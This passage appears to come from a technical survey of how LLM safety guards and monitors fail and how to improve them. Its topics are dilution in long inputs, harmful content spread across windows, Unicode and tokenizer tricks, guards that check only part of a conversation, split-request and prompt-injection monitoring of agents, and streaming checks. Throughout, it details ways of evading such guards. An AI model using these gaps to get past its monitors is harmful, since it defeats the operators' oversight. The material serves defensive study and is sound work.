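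A guard could let weak evidence from many windows add up by using a rule called noisy-or, but harmless documents would then look dangerous just because they were long. The rule treats each window's score yᵢ as an independent probability and computes 1 − (1 − y₁)(1 − y₂)…(1 − yₙ). *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning* (2018) found the rule seriously flawed when training systems to recognise speech sounds. In one example, 130 short slices of a recording each had only a 2% probability of containing a certain sound, but the rule put the probability for the whole recording at 93%. A guard using the rule would give the contract a 55% chance of being unsafe if its 39 windows each scored 2%.

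### Three remedies from the LongGuard study

Chen and colleagues also tested three remedies that require no retraining.

The chunked detection method cuts the input into segments of 64, 128, 256 or 512 words and flags the whole input if the guard flags any segment. The segments do not overlap, so a boundary can cut an unsafe passage in two. The method uses only the guard's verdicts, so it also works with guards whose internals are secret.

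Attention-head sharpening keeps the text in one piece and changes how the guard distributes its attention. In selected heads, it divides every attention score by a number τ between 0 and 1 before the softmax function turns the scores into weights. This raises the ratio between any two weights to the power 1/τ. In the earlier example of an unsafe passage among 40,000 harmless tokens, the ratio was 50 and the passage got 11% of the attention. With τ = 0.5, the ratio becomes 50², or 2,500, and the passage gets 86%.

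The researchers sharpened only the 1%, 5% or 10% of heads that most consistently favoured unsafe passages in their tests. Unlike their earlier experiment on attention, sharpening does not require knowing where the unsafe passage is. It requires access to the guard's internal computations, so it cannot be used on guards that a supplier offers only as an online service.

To route by length, the researchers found which segment length or sharpening setting worked best for each guard at each of eight text lengths, separately for prompts and responses. Leaving the guard unchanged was also an option. In use, the guard first classifies the whole text as usual. If the result is "unsafe", it stands. Otherwise, the system looks up the best setting for that length and runs the guard again.

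Chen and colleagues tested six guards on five sets of long texts. One set was a held-out part of their main test, two consisted of long jailbreak prompts, and two consisted of long responses. The table shows the average change across the five sets. The change is measured in points of F1 for the three sets that included harmless texts, and in points of unsafe recall for the two sets of jailbreak prompts. Both methods used routing.

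| Guard | Chunked detection | Attention-head sharpening |
|---|---|---|
| NemotronGuard V3 | +40.0 | +26.8 |
| NemotronGuard V2 | +40.0 | +28.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | +26.4 | +11.5 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | +22.7 | +6.2 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, strict | +1.8 | +1.6 |
| PolyGuard | −0.1 | +1.3 |
| Mean | +21.8 | +12.6 |

On the main test, chunked detection almost removed the effect of length. At 32,768 words, the guards' mean F1 was 79.4% with chunked detection and 40.2% without it. The method also helped when the harmless filler was conversation, computer code or Chinese text, with gains of 12 to 24 points.

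PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard gained almost nothing because they already did well on these sets. The average also overstates how much some other guards benefited. On one set of jailbreak prompts, 88% of YuFeng-XGuard's original answers were in an unreadable format. Splitting the prompts raised its recall there from 11% to 100%, but its average gain on the other four sets was only 6 points.

All six guards reached 100% recall on that set when they used chunked detection. The prompts in that set contain many harmful example exchanges, so most segments include something the guard can detect. Neither set of jailbreak prompts includes harmless texts, so a guard that flagged everything would also have scored 100%.

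Routing added little. Chunked detection with one fixed setting raised the average over the five sets from 61.8 to 82.2, and the full routing system reached 83.6. An operator could get most of the benefit by choosing one sensible segment length.

False positives rose, as expected from the arithmetic. On the main test, routing raised the guards' average false positive rate from 16.9% to 29.4% with chunked detection and to 21.9% with sharpening. The effect of the segment count is clearer without routing. With 256-word segments, the false positive rate was 14% on the shortest texts, which fit into one segment, and 45% on the longest, which needed 128 segments. With 64-word segments, the longest texts needed 512 segments, and the rate was 75%.

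Even these figures may be too low for ordinary documents, because the filler was the filtered Wikipedia text. If the safe test passage accounts for the first 14%, a false positive rate of only about 0.4% on each of the other 127 segments is enough to bring the total to 45%.

*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) supports this concern with tests of nine prompt injection detectors on complete scientific papers, résumés, code changes and email threads. On the papers, the first version of Meta's Prompt Guard missed 62% of injections and flagged 4% of harmless papers, while the second missed none but flagged 75% of harmless papers. Splitting the documents into shorter segments reduced the number of missed injections but produced many more false positives. No detector balanced the two kinds of error well at any segment size, and Liu and colleagues conclude that splitting alone isn't enough.

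In the LongGuard tests, chunked detection processed 1.4 times as many tokens as the guard alone on the shortest texts and 2.9 times as many on the longest. Sharpening processed 1.5 to 1.8 times as many. It uses extra tokens because the guard processes the text again whenever its first verdict is "safe", as it usually is for ordinary traffic. Chen and colleagues recommend sharpening when computation is limited, and chunked detection when recall matters most or the guard is closed.

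### Content spread across windows

The remedies so far help with unsafe passages that a guard would recognise on their own. *HaloGuard 1.0* makes a broader claim for overlapping windows. It describes two ways to evade a guard that truncates its input. An attacker can use harmless text to push the harmful request past the cut, or spread the request out so that each region of the input looks safe. According to the report, scanning with a sliding window catches both.

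The claim about the first follows from the coverage guarantee, as long as the request fits in a window. The claim about the second conflicts with HaloGuard's aggregation rule. The guard judges each window separately, and the rule flags the input only if at least one window is unsafe. If every region looks safe, every window passes and so does the input. The claim can hold only when at least one window looks unsafe, for instance because the parts of the request lie close together. The report gives no test results alongside the claim.

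How close the parts must be to share a window depends on the window length W and the stride S. With W = 512 and S = 256, two sentences always share a window if the stretch from the start of the first to the end of the second is at most 257 tokens, and never do if it is longer than 512. A smaller stride raises the first limit toward 512, but only a longer window raises the second, and longer windows make dilution worse.

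Suppose the school kitchen receives two cookbooks. A recipe on page 1 uses two spoonfuls from jar 4 in the first cookbook and from jar 5 in the second. Page 30 is identical in both and lists jar 4 as chopped peanuts and jar 5 as oats, so only the first cookbook puts peanuts in the food. A guard that reads the pages separately has no reason to treat the two versions of page 1 differently, because "jar 4" and "jar 5" sound equally harmless. It also reads the same page 30 in both, so it either blocks both cookbooks or passes both.

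A better aggregation rule would not help. The guard processes every word, but the rule that makes the final decision receives only the list of verdicts. Both cookbooks produce the same list, so by the same-view argument any rule must treat them alike. Scores carry a little more information than verdicts, but they help only if the harmful combination changes the score of at least one window. Here the guard has no basis for scoring jar 4 above jar 5.

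*Prompt Overflow* (2026) reported that several guards that judge each window separately failed on harmful content spread across a long input, even when the windows overlapped.

### Checks that take in the whole input

A network monitor avoids this failure by reassembling packets before it searches them. A guard can do the equivalent by checking the whole text as well as the segments. In the LongGuard study's routing system, the guard already judges the complete input before any splitting, and either step can flag it. Checking segments reveals short passages that dilution would hide. Only the whole-text pass can connect content on page 1 with content on page 30, though it may still miss the link, and the LongGuard tests did not measure how often guards make such connections.

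The operator also has to decide which inputs receive the second pass. *HaloGuard 1.0* recommends using its larger model to review cases where the smaller one's output is uncertain. This works for borderline passages, but when harmful content is spread across windows, the small guard may classify each window as safe with high confidence, so nothing would trigger the review. Sending every input above a certain length to the second guard avoids this problem but takes more compute.

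A guard for long inputs should have a context window that fits them, but a larger model does not necessarily have better recall. In the LongGuard study, Llama Guard 4 (12 billion parameters) flagged only 9% of the unsafe texts at 4,096 words, while PolyGuard (7 billion) flagged 87%. An operator should choose the second guard by its recall and false positive rate at the lengths it needs to handle.

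If the second pass is too slow to run while the user waits, the operator can run it afterwards, as *HaloGuard 1.0* suggests for its sliding window. This can help the operator find abusive accounts and improve the guard, but it cannot block a response the user has already received.

Another option is to summarize each window and have a second classifier judge the summaries together. *HaloGuard 1.0* warns that a summary may drop the detail that matters. In the cookbook example, a summary such as "list of storage jars" would leave out the peanuts.

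Sometimes the operator knows in advance which part of the input every window needs. To check whether an answer agreed with a long source passage, Ronchetti split the passage into windows and attached the question and answer to each one. The result stayed close to chance, but the embeddings used for the comparison had also failed on short texts, so the test is weak evidence of how well the design would work with a better classifier. An operator could use the same design to attach a user's instruction to every window of an uploaded document, but it would not connect two distant parts of the document.

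An output guard can help without having to connect the scattered parts of the input. If the protected model combines those parts and writes a harmful response, the harm may be explicit in the response, which is often much shorter than the input.

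## How do character encodings and tokenizers make the two views differ?

A guard that reads a whole message may still process it in a different form from the protected model. Computers store text as numbers, and two different sequences of numbers can look identical on a screen. A language model works from the numbers, so a guard can miss a word that a person would recognise.

### Several ways to store one word

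Unicode, the standard that nearly all software uses for text, gives each character a number called a code point. The word "café" can be written with four code points, using a single one for "é", or with five, using an ordinary "e" followed by a separate accent. The two versions look the same to a reader, but a program that compares code points treats them as different words.

*Unicode Normalization Forms* (Whistler, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of equivalence. The composed and decomposed versions of "é" are canonically equivalent, meaning they represent the same character and should always look and behave the same. Compatibility equivalence is looser and links ordinary characters to variants such as superscript digits and the single characters for the Roman numeral IV and the letters "ffi". These variants may look different from the ordinary characters, and sometimes the difference carries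 meaning.

Look-alike letters are not equivalent in either sense. The Cyrillic letter "с" looks like a Latin "c" but sounds like an English "s". *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (Davis and Suignard, 2025) gives the example of "scope", which has a look-alike written entirely in Cyrillic letters that shares no code points with it.

Invisible characters can change what a word means. The zero-width non-joiner takes up no space and keeps the letters on either side of it from connecting. Davis and Suignard show a Persian word that means "names" without this character and "a letter" with it.

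### Two tokenizers, one string

The guard and the protected model may have different tokenizers, so they may turn the same code points into different tokens. For example, according to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card*, Llama Prompt Guard 2 is built on DeBERTa, a family of small Microsoft models, but screens prompts for Meta's much larger Llama models.

Suppose a guard's vocabulary has a token for "café" in its four-code-point form. When the five-code-point form arrives, the tokenizer has to build the word from smaller pieces. The input still contains all the information the guard needs, but the guard may have learned little about this combination of pieces during training and so give it too little weight.

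Some tokenizers lose information by replacing every character outside their vocabulary with the same "unknown" token, so two different words can reach the guard as the same tokens. The same-view argument then applies. Other tokenizers rewrite characters into a standard form before splitting the text, which can create a mismatch that the operator did not program.

The guard usually fails because the protected model recovers the meaning of altered text that the guard was not trained to recognise. The protected model is normally larger and has learned from more varied text, including misspellings and unusual formats. *HaloGuard 1.0* notes that some users hide harmful requests by changing their encoding and formatting.

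An operator can reduce the difference by choosing a guard from the protected model's family that uses the same tokenizer. Both models then receive the same tokens, but the smaller guard may still be worse at interpreting them.

### What normalization repairs, leaves and damages

Unicode normalization removes some of the variation before either model receives the text. Whistler describes four normal forms. The two that matter most here are NFC, which merges only canonical equivalents, and NFKC, which also merges compatibility equivalents. The algorithm has three steps:

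1. It breaks every character into its parts, so that "é" becomes "e" and an accent. For NFKC, it also replaces variants such as superscripts with ordinary characters.
2. It sorts accents and other marks into a fixed order.
3. It recombines letters and marks into single characters where the standard allows it.

Two equivalent texts then have exactly the same code points. The table shows the effect on some harmless examples.

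| Original text | After NFC | After NFKC |
|---|---|---|
| "café" with a separate accent | "café" with a single "é" | "café" with a single "é" |
| "office" with one character for "ffi" | Unchanged | "office" in six ordinary letters |
| "Henry IV" with one character for "IV" | Unchanged | "Henry IV" in ordinary letters |
| "scope" in Cyrillic letters | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Persian word with a zero-width non-joiner | Unchanged | Unchanged |
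| 2² | Unchanged | 22 |
| 1¼ | Unchanged | 11/4 |

NFKC converts the different versions of "café", "office" and "Henry IV" to a single form of each, so a guard has to recognise only that form. It does not change the Cyrillic "scope", because Cyrillic letters are not variants of Latin ones. According to Microsoft's *Using Unicode Normalization to Represent Strings*, normalization can reduce the number of alternative representations but cannot eliminate them.

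NFKC can also change what a text means. It turns 2², which is 4, into 22, and changes 1¼ cups of flour in a recipe to 11/4 cups, which is 2¾. Whistler warns that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text" and compares it to converting text to upper or lower case, which is useful for some comparisons but loses distinctions.

Plain English text is mostly safe. No normal form changes ASCII characters, the basic set of unaccented letters, digits and common punctuation.

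### Detecting look-alike letters

The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard, has a separate method for look-alikes. Davis and Suignard define a "skeleton" for each string, a simplified version that a program computes in four steps. It puts right-to-left text in the order in which a reader would see it, separates accents from letters, removes characters that normally have no visible effect, and replaces each remaining character with the representative of its look-alike group. Two strings are confusable if their skeletons match, as they do for the Latin and Cyrillic versions of "scope".

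This works well for usernames and web addresses because a website can compare a new name with a list of known names. A guard has no such list, since people can word a harmful request in countless ways.

Giving the guard the skeleton of the whole message instead could garble the text. In one of the standard's worked examples, the digit 1 becomes a lowercase L, so "11 eggs" would turn into "ll eggs". Davis and Suignard state that skeletons are not intended for display and can change between Unicode versions. They compare a skeleton to a hash code, a value that a program computes only for comparison.

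In *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, the developer paultendo found that the look-alike table and normalization map some characters to different replacements. A program that applies both can get different results depending on which it applies first.

Another check flags strings that mix scripts, such as a Latin word with one Cyrillic letter. A word written entirely in one script passes this check even if it looks like a word in another, and ordinary writing sometimes fails it, as with "USB-кабель", the usual Russian term for a USB cable. Davis and Suignard caution that a check for look-alikes in other scripts would flag many legitimate strings, because many Latin and Cyrillic letters resemble each other. An unusual mix of scripts is therefore a better reason to send a message to a second guard than to block it.

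### Forwarding the text that the guard checked

Suppose an operator decides to normalize. The application can give the original text x or the normalized text n(x) to either model, which makes four arrangements:

| Guard reads | Protected model reads | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | The views match, but the guard has to recognise every variant. |
| Normalized | Original | The guard may be unable to distinguish texts that the model treats differently. |
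| Original | Normalized | The model may receive a word that was not in the text the guard checked. |
| Normalized | Normalized | The views match, and the guard has fewer variants to recognise. |

A programmer can easily create the second arrangement by accident, by treating normalization as part of the guard and leaving the rest of the application unchanged. Suppose the school kitchen's guard blocks recipes with more than 10 grams of salt. A maths teacher submits a recipe with 2² grams, meaning 4, and someone else submits an otherwise identical recipe with 22 grams. NFKC changes 2² to 22, so the guard blocks both recipes, even though the teacher's contains only 4 grams.

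If only the guard receives the normalized text, g(x) is the same for both recipes while m(x) differs. By the same-view argument, the guard must either block the teacher's harmless recipe or pass the salty one. If the assistant also receives the normalized text, the guard's verdict is correct for both recipes, because the assistant would put 22 grams on either shopping list. The application still gets the teacher's amount wrong, but no salty recipe gets past the guard.

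The protected model must therefore receive the normalized text, just as the monitor and the host both receive the packets rewritten by the network normalizer.

The third arrangement, in which normalization comes after the guard, can be worse. An older security report from the Unicode Consortium describes a gateway that searches for the word "delete". The gateway passes "deXlete", where X is a character with no meaning in ordinary text. A later program silently removes the X, so the forbidden word appears after the check. The report recommends replacing an invalid character with a visible marker instead of deleting it, so that the letters around it stay apart. According to the Consortium's *Stabilized Technical Report*, the Consortium has not maintained the security report since 2014 and newer standards have superseded parts of it, but the reasoning about deletion does not depend on the version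 of Unicode.

The blogger jefftk, in *Is Unicode Safe?*, describes a program that makes user input safe for a database and then converts wide characters to ordinary ones, which can undo the protection. The conversion should come first, but in software with many layers, the programmer may not know that it happens.

The order also determines whether an unknown later normalization step makes the model's text differ from the guard's. Whistler explains that any chain of normalizations gives the same result as a single one, and that this result merges compatibility equivalents if any step in the chain does. If the guard reads NFC text and a later layer applies NFKC, the model receives "22" where the guard read "2²". If the application applies NFKC before the guard reads the text, a later NFC or NFKC step changes nothing.

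All components should also use the same version of Unicode. Normalization gives the same result in any two versions for characters that exist in both, but older software may not normalize newly added characters correctly.

### Length limits and spotlighting

Normalization can make a text longer, so an application should check the length afterwards. The Unicode Consortium's older report gives 18 times as the maximum growth in characters under NFKC. Only a few extremely rare characters cause such growth, and ordinary text hardly changes length. But a text that passes a length check before normalization can still exceed the limit afterwards.

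When a guard uses sliding windows, the application should normalize the whole text before splitting it. Whistler notes that any piece of a normalized text is itself normalized, so the windows don't need to be normalized again. Joining normalized pieces can produce text that isn't normalized, because one piece may end in a letter and the next may begin with an accent that combines with that letter. An application that normalizes each message separately and then joins them therefore has to normalize again, at least around the joins.

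The order of steps matters even more with Microsoft's spotlighting feature, which is meant to protect a model from prompt injections in documents. According to Microsoft's *Prompt shields content filtering*, the service converts each document to base-64, a way of writing any data with 64 basic characters, and configures the model to treat the converted text as less trustworthy than the user's instructions. Spotlighting is off by default.

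Base-64 uses four characters for every three bytes, so a document of 9,000 plain English characters becomes 12,000 characters long. If an application applied a 10,000-character limit to the original, the document would pass, even though its encoded version exceeds the limit. The number of tokens usually grows by more than a third, because tokenizers split base-64 into shorter pieces than ordinary English. Microsoft warns that spotlighting adds tokens, which can raise costs and push a long document over the input size limit.

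If the guard scans the document before encoding, it processes ordinary text of the kind it was trained on. After encoding, it has to classify a string of apparently random letters, and it might also flag the encoding itself, since Microsoft lists attempts to get around a system's rules through encoding among the attacks that Prompt Shields detects. A sensible order is to normalize the document, scan it, encode it, and check the length of the result before sending it to the model.

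With this order, the guard and the model receive different characters, an apparent exception to the forwarding rule. Because base-64 is reversible, the guard's text still contains everything in the model's text. NFKC, however, permanently merges different texts, so its output must go to both models. Spotlighting still relies on the protected model to decode the document correctly. If the model makes decoding errors, it works from text the guard did not check.

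### Training guards on altered text

Normalization cannot undo every alteration, so developers also train guards to recognise altered text. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes the most detailed program of this kind. Its developers automatically rewrote training prompts with different encodings, layouts, spacing and characters. The pool from which they drew the training data contains about 210,000 altered records and about 623,000 unaltered ones. For translated prompts, they chose from 20 changes that work in any script and 11 that work only in the Latin alphabet.

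The developers altered harmless prompts in the same ways as harmful ones, because a guard that saw unusual formatting only in harmful prompts could learn to treat the formatting itself as a sign of harm. That guard would do well on a test of altered harmful prompts but would also block programmers who pasted in encoded files. The developers wanted only to familiarise the guard with common alterations, not to teach it to decode anything a user might invent.

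Encoded training data is hard to check. The developers used another language model to review their training records, but it skipped the encoded ones because it could not decode them. The labels on those records therefore depend on the labels of the original prompts, which is reasonable as long as the encoding preserves the request.

It is unclear how much this training helps. The smaller HaloGuard model has an average F1 of 90.9% across seven tests, but this figure reflects all of its training data. To isolate the effect, the developers would have to train a second guard without the altered prompts and compare the two. *HaloGuard 1.0* lists turning robustness "from a claim into a measured trend" as future work.

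Meta gave Llama Prompt Guard 2 a modified tokenizer meant to resist attacks that insert spaces or break words into unusual tokens. On Meta's private test of English jailbreaks, the version with 86 million parameters catches 97.5% of them at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 21.2% for its predecessor. But Meta credits this gain to a new training objective, which penalises the guard for certain overconfident scores on harmless prompts, and gives no separate figure for the tokenizer.

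A hardened tokenizer changes only the guard view, so it has limits similar to normalizing only the guard's copy. "The café is now here" and "The café is nowhere" differ by a single space. A tokenizer that ignored all spaces would make them identical to the guard, but the protected model would still distinguish them. The tokenizer should therefore ignore only differences that do not matter to the protected model.

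An operator can measure these defences by testing the guard on the same labelled prompts in their original and altered forms, with the threshold unchanged. The test should include harmless prompts in both forms. It should also check whether the protected model understands the altered prompts, because a miss by the guard matters much less if the model can't understand the request.

### Costs for other languages, mathematics and code

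These defences are most likely to harm users who don't write in plain English. Replacing every look-alike with a Latin letter would turn the Russian word "сор" ("litter") into "cop". Deleting invisible characters would change the Persian word for "a letter" into the word for "names" and, as Davis and Suignard show, misspell the Sinhala name of Sri Lanka. They recommend that systems for usernames and other identifiers allow invisible characters only in contexts where a language needs them. An operator could adapt that rule for ordinary text, but this requires knowledge of each script.

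Guards can also learn to associate a script with harm. An early version of HaloGuard was trained on translations of harmful prompts but not of harmless ones, and it flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. Translating both kinds reduced the problem but did not remove it. The smaller released model wrongly flags 68.5% of safe prompts in Indic languages such as Hindi and Tamil, and 62.7% in Southeast Asian languages. For English, the report gives 22.1% in its table of results and 4.3% in its text. The developers attribute the false alarms in these Asian languages to thin coverage in the training data. A check that treats unfamiliar characters as suspicious would add to them.

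Besides damaging exponents, NFKC replaces special letterforms in mathematics with ordinary ones. A physicist may use a script ℋ and a plain H for different quantities in the same equation, and NFKC turns both into H. A student who asked for help with that equation would get an answer based on the altered version.

For text of this kind, an operator can send an NFC version to both models and give the guard an additional NFKC copy. The protected model then receives 2² intact, and the guard still checks exactly the text that the model receives. The application blocks the message if the guard flags either version. When the two versions differ, the guard needs a second pass, which adds another chance of a false alarm. ASCII text is identical in both versions, so most English messages need only one pass.

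Most program code is ASCII too, so normalization doesn't change it. The exceptions are comments, names and strings, where unusual characters may be essential. A Unicode Consortium standard for source code describes how two lines of code can look the same to a reviewer although the stored text differs, which lets a dishonest contributor disguise malicious code. A programmer who asks an assistant to find such a line needs the model to receive the original characters, because replacing look-alikes or deleting invisible characters would remove the evidence.

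## What if the guard sees only part of a conversation?

A language model keeps no memory between messages, so the application resends the whole conversation each time the user writes: the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the earlier messages and replies, any retrieved documents, and the results of any tools the model has used. The protected model processes all of this together, but the guard may receive only the newest message, even when the whole conversation would easily fit in its context window. Operators often choose this arrangement.

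### Checking only some of the messages

Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running language models, includes configurable guards called Guardrails. Developers can tag the parts of a prompt they want checked, and the guard skips the rest. AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* gives several reasons to leave text unchecked. The developer wrote the system prompt, the search results may come from trusted sources, and the earlier messages "may have already been evaluated". Checking less text is also faster and cheaper. If a prompt has no tags, the guard checks all of it, but the filter for prompt attacks doesn't work without tags.

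In Converse, Bedrock's interface for conversations, developers mark blocks of content instead. AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* warns that once a developer marks one block anywhere in the messages, the guard skips all unmarked blocks, though filters for specific words still check them. So marking one message to make sure the guard checks it turns off most checks on the others.

When the model uses tools, the guard in Converse does not check the tools' results, their descriptions, or the instructions that the model writes for them. If an assistant reads web pages or emails through a tool, this guard therefore does not check that outside text, which is the usual source of prompt injections. Bedrock lets an application send tool results to the guard in a separate call. AWS also reports how many characters the guard checked out of the total, 39 of 72 in its example, so an operator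 can measure how much text goes unchecked.

Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, has an option to check only the latest user message. The option is off by default, but Strands Agents' *BedrockGuardrailConfig* recommends it to save time and money in long conversations. According to Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, Kong's plugin for Bedrock's guards checks only inputs by default and lets operators choose which parts of the conversation to send.

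Selective checking can also reduce false alarms, although AWS doesn't list this among its reasons. If the school kitchen's system prompt includes an instruction never to suggest peanuts, a guard that looks for mentions of peanuts may flag the prompt itself. A harmless message that triggers the guard once would stay in the history and could trigger it again on every later turn.

In a large company, the people responsible for safety may not write the tags themselves. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* describes two modes that an administrator can set. Comprehensive mode, which AWS calls the "safer default", checks everything regardless of tags. Selective mode follows the tags and suits companies that trust their developers to tag the right text.

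This control is easy to misconfigure, as the instructions for an earlier version show. AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026) advises administrators to set the guard to "ignore" tags so that developers cannot use them to bypass it, but the sample policy directly below uses the opposite setting, "honor".

### When safe turns add up to an unsafe conversation

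Skipping messages because the guard has already checked them assumes that messages judged safe separately are also safe together. It also assumes that the same guard checked them under the same policy, which may be false if the application imported an old conversation or the operator later changed the policy.

Suppose the kitchen's salt guard divides the grams of salt by 20 to get a score and blocks anything above 0.5, which matches its limit of 10 grams. A user asks for a soup with 4 grams of salt, then twice asks the assistant to add 4 more. Each message scores 0.2, so a guard that checks only the newest message passes all three, and the soup ends up with 12 grams. A guard that checked the whole conversation would score it 0.6 and block it.

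By the same-view argument, this guard has to give "Add 4 grams more" the same verdict whether the soup already contains 8 grams or none.

Adding up the scores would solve the problem in the salt example, but not in general. A teacher might mention that a pupil in class 4B is allergic to sesame and, several turns later, ask for a hummus recipe for class 4B. Neither message is suspicious on its own, so the sum stays near zero. A harmless conversation could also cross the threshold just by being long, as with the noisy-or rule for windows.

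Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, call this kind of failure conversational risk accumulation and define it by three conditions:

1. The conversation as a whole violates the policy.
2. Every turn, judged alone, scores below the guard's threshold for single turns.
3. A scoring function that takes the earlier turns into account would reach its own threshold at some point.

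The third condition leaves out conversations whose harm is undetectable even with the full history.

Earlier turns can also show that a message is harmless. "How do I kill it?" looks alarming alone, but not after a question about a program that has stopped responding. A guard that receives only the latest message can therefore raise false alarms that the history would have prevented.

### What the guard remembers and what it costs

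A guard can judge each message alone, reread the full history on every turn, or keep a running summary. The table compares these designs for a conversation of 20 turns with 500 new tokens each, assuming a 200-token summary.

| Text the guard receives | What it loses | Tokens read over 20 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Latest turn | Everything earlier | 10,000 |
| Full history | Nothing, until the history exceeds its context window | 105,000 |
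| Summary and latest turn | Whatever the summary leaves out | About 14,000, plus the cost of writing the summaries |

If a conversation has T turns of k tokens each, a guard that rereads all of it after every turn processes kT(T + 1)/2 tokens, so doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the total. The guard can avoid much of this work by saving its internal computations for earlier tokens, but it then needs memory for every open conversation.

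Giving the guard the full history also brings back dilution, which worsens with each harmless turn. A running summary keeps the text short, but it may drop a detail, such as the sesame allergy, that matters only after a later turn. *Magnet* (2026), a study of misuse across several conversations, found that compressing the record along a single dimension was poorly suited to the task because the relevant signal could be lost in noisy content.

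Mishra and colleagues built a compact alternative that tracks three quantities over a conversation: how far the subject has moved from the user's original aim, how much sensitive information has accumulated, and whether the model has become less likely to refuse. A simple weighted average of the three did little better than guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.60 on the researchers' rewritten test conversations. A small trained network, CRA-Net, did much better, reaching an AUROC of 0.919 on 972 conversations with human-written messages after training only on synthetic conversations.

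Two existing guards scored very differently on full transcripts of the same conversations, with the smallest Qwen3Guard at 0.997 and a small version of Llama Guard 3 at 0.695. Access to the history is evidently not enough if the guard cannot use it well. The harmful conversations came from a collection of attacks and the harmless ones from public chats, so differences in subject or style may also have helped the better guards.

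Conversation tests can contain even simpler clues to the right answer. Mishra and colleagues found that in CoSafe, an existing collection, every harmful conversation had three user turns and every harmless one had a single turn, so a program that only counted turns would have scored perfectly. For their main test, they gave all conversations eight user turns and paired harmful ones with harmless ones on the same topic.

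*CompanionSafe* (2026) describes a guard for AI companions that reads the conversation so far together with the latest response. To build the training data, its developers found the first response that broke the rules in each unsafe conversation. They used the conversation through that response as an unsafe example, and the same conversation without its last turn as a safe one. The two examples share most of their text, so the guard cannot tell them apart by subject. This method works only when harm begins at an identifiable response.

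### Monitors that follow a sequence of requests

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested how much conversation history helps monitors when an AI agent carries out a series of tasks. In one set of conversations, the user split a harmful goal into three to thirteen innocuous-looking requests. In another, a tool returned a prompt injection. The monitors, mostly general-purpose language models with special instructions, scored suspicion from 1 to 10 as each conversation progressed.

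The table gives results for four monitors based on the model Gemma 4. Recall was measured with each monitor limited to flagging at most 10% of harmless conversations. "In time" means that the first flag came after the agent first committed to something harmful and before the action that completed the harmful goal.

| Monitor | Split requests: recall | In time | Injections: recall | In time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
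| Reads the agent's current message, judges the action | 78.4% | 33.4% | 81.5% | 62.4% |
| Reads the full history, judges the action | 94.3% | 43.3% | 99.7% | 94.9% |
| Reads the full history, judges the overall intent | 95.6% | 16.6% | No usable threshold | – |
| Extracts quotations from the history, then scores them | 93.2% | 49.5% | 99.5% | 90.0% |

The first two rows are the cleanest comparison because both monitors are given the same question at the same points in the conversation. Adding the history raised recall by 16 points on split requests and 18 points on injections. The gain on split requests might be larger if every step looked harmless. In many of these conversations, the agent did something recognisably harmful several requests before the end, and a monitor could detect that without the history.

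A monitor that sees the full history can still fail if it judges the wrong thing. In the injection test, the monitor that judged overall intent flagged at least 63% of harmless conversations at every threshold. Those conversations contained malicious text, as the harmful ones did, but the agent had ignored it. A monitor that looks for malicious intent anywhere in the history finds it in both kinds of conversation, so it has to consider what the agent did to tell them apart.

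Pramod and colleagues also tested sequential monitor instructions from a 2025 study by Chen Yueh-Han, Nitish Joshi and others. These monitors read the accumulating user messages and tool results but not the agent's actions. The simplest version caught 94.4% of the conversations with split requests but had no usable threshold for injections. When Pramod and colleagues gave it the agent's actions and asked it to judge them, it caught 73.2% of the injections and still caught 93.7% of the split requests. So the missing part of a conversation can be the model's side as well as the user's, which is why Anthropic's exchange classifier judges prompt and response together.

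No monitor flagged more than half of the split-request conversations at the right time, so recall overstates how useful the monitors would be in practice. Most of the other flags came too early, often on a preparatory step. An operator who acted on them would interrupt users before the agent had done anything harmful. The timing figures are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the test conversations. Choosing them on separate data lowered Gemma's results for split requests by about 12 points on average.

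The monitors also wrongly flagged refusals. Pramod and colleagues made copies of the harmful conversations, changed so that the agent refused at the first harmful step. With most of the models, monitors that judged actions flagged between 28% and 48% of these copies. A single Gemma model wrote all the agents' responses and tool results, so the error rates could differ on real traffic.

Giving a guard more history does not always help. Pramod and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hills and colleagues in which an agent spread a hidden task over several code changes. Monitors that merely received more history missed the task, and only one that kept track of growing suspicion caught it.

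### Judging a response before it is finished

Most chat applications stream their responses, displaying the text while the model is still writing it. A guard can judge the complete response only if the user waits until the model finishes. Checking earlier shortens the wait, but the guard then has to judge a partial response. The rest of the text does not exist yet, so the operator can correct this mismatch only by waiting longer.

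AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes. In synchronous mode, the default, Bedrock holds each piece of the response until the guard has checked it. In asynchronous mode, it sends the pieces immediately and checks them in the background. This adds no delay, but the user may receive inappropriate text before the guard blocks the rest. Bedrock cannot mask sensitive information in this mode.

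NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for adding guards to applications, offers the same choice but has the opposite default. When a developer turns on streaming checks, the toolkit sends each chunk to the user before checking it, according to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*. A chunk has 200 tokens by default, so the user may receive about 150 words of unsafe text before the guard reacts. With the other setting, the user never receives a chunk that the guard blocks.

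Even if the guard detects a problem in a later chunk, the user keeps every earlier chunk that passed. Suppose a response gives a recipe and reveals only in its last sentence that the "special powder" from the first step is ground peanuts. The guard can withhold that sentence, but the user already has the recipe.

Chunks have the same boundary problem as windows. NeMo Guardrails reduces it by adding the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk to each new one. Each check after the first covers 250 tokens and starts 200 tokens after the one before. By the formula for windows, any passage of up to 51 tokens always falls entirely within at least one check. This is enough for most sentences, but not for instructions that run over several paragraphs.

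NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* recommends chunks of 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need context. Chunks of 128 tokens shorten the delay, but the guard is more likely to miss violations that span two chunks. Bedrock's agents call the guard after every 50 characters by default, or about eight words, according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026). A longer interval reduces the number of calls.

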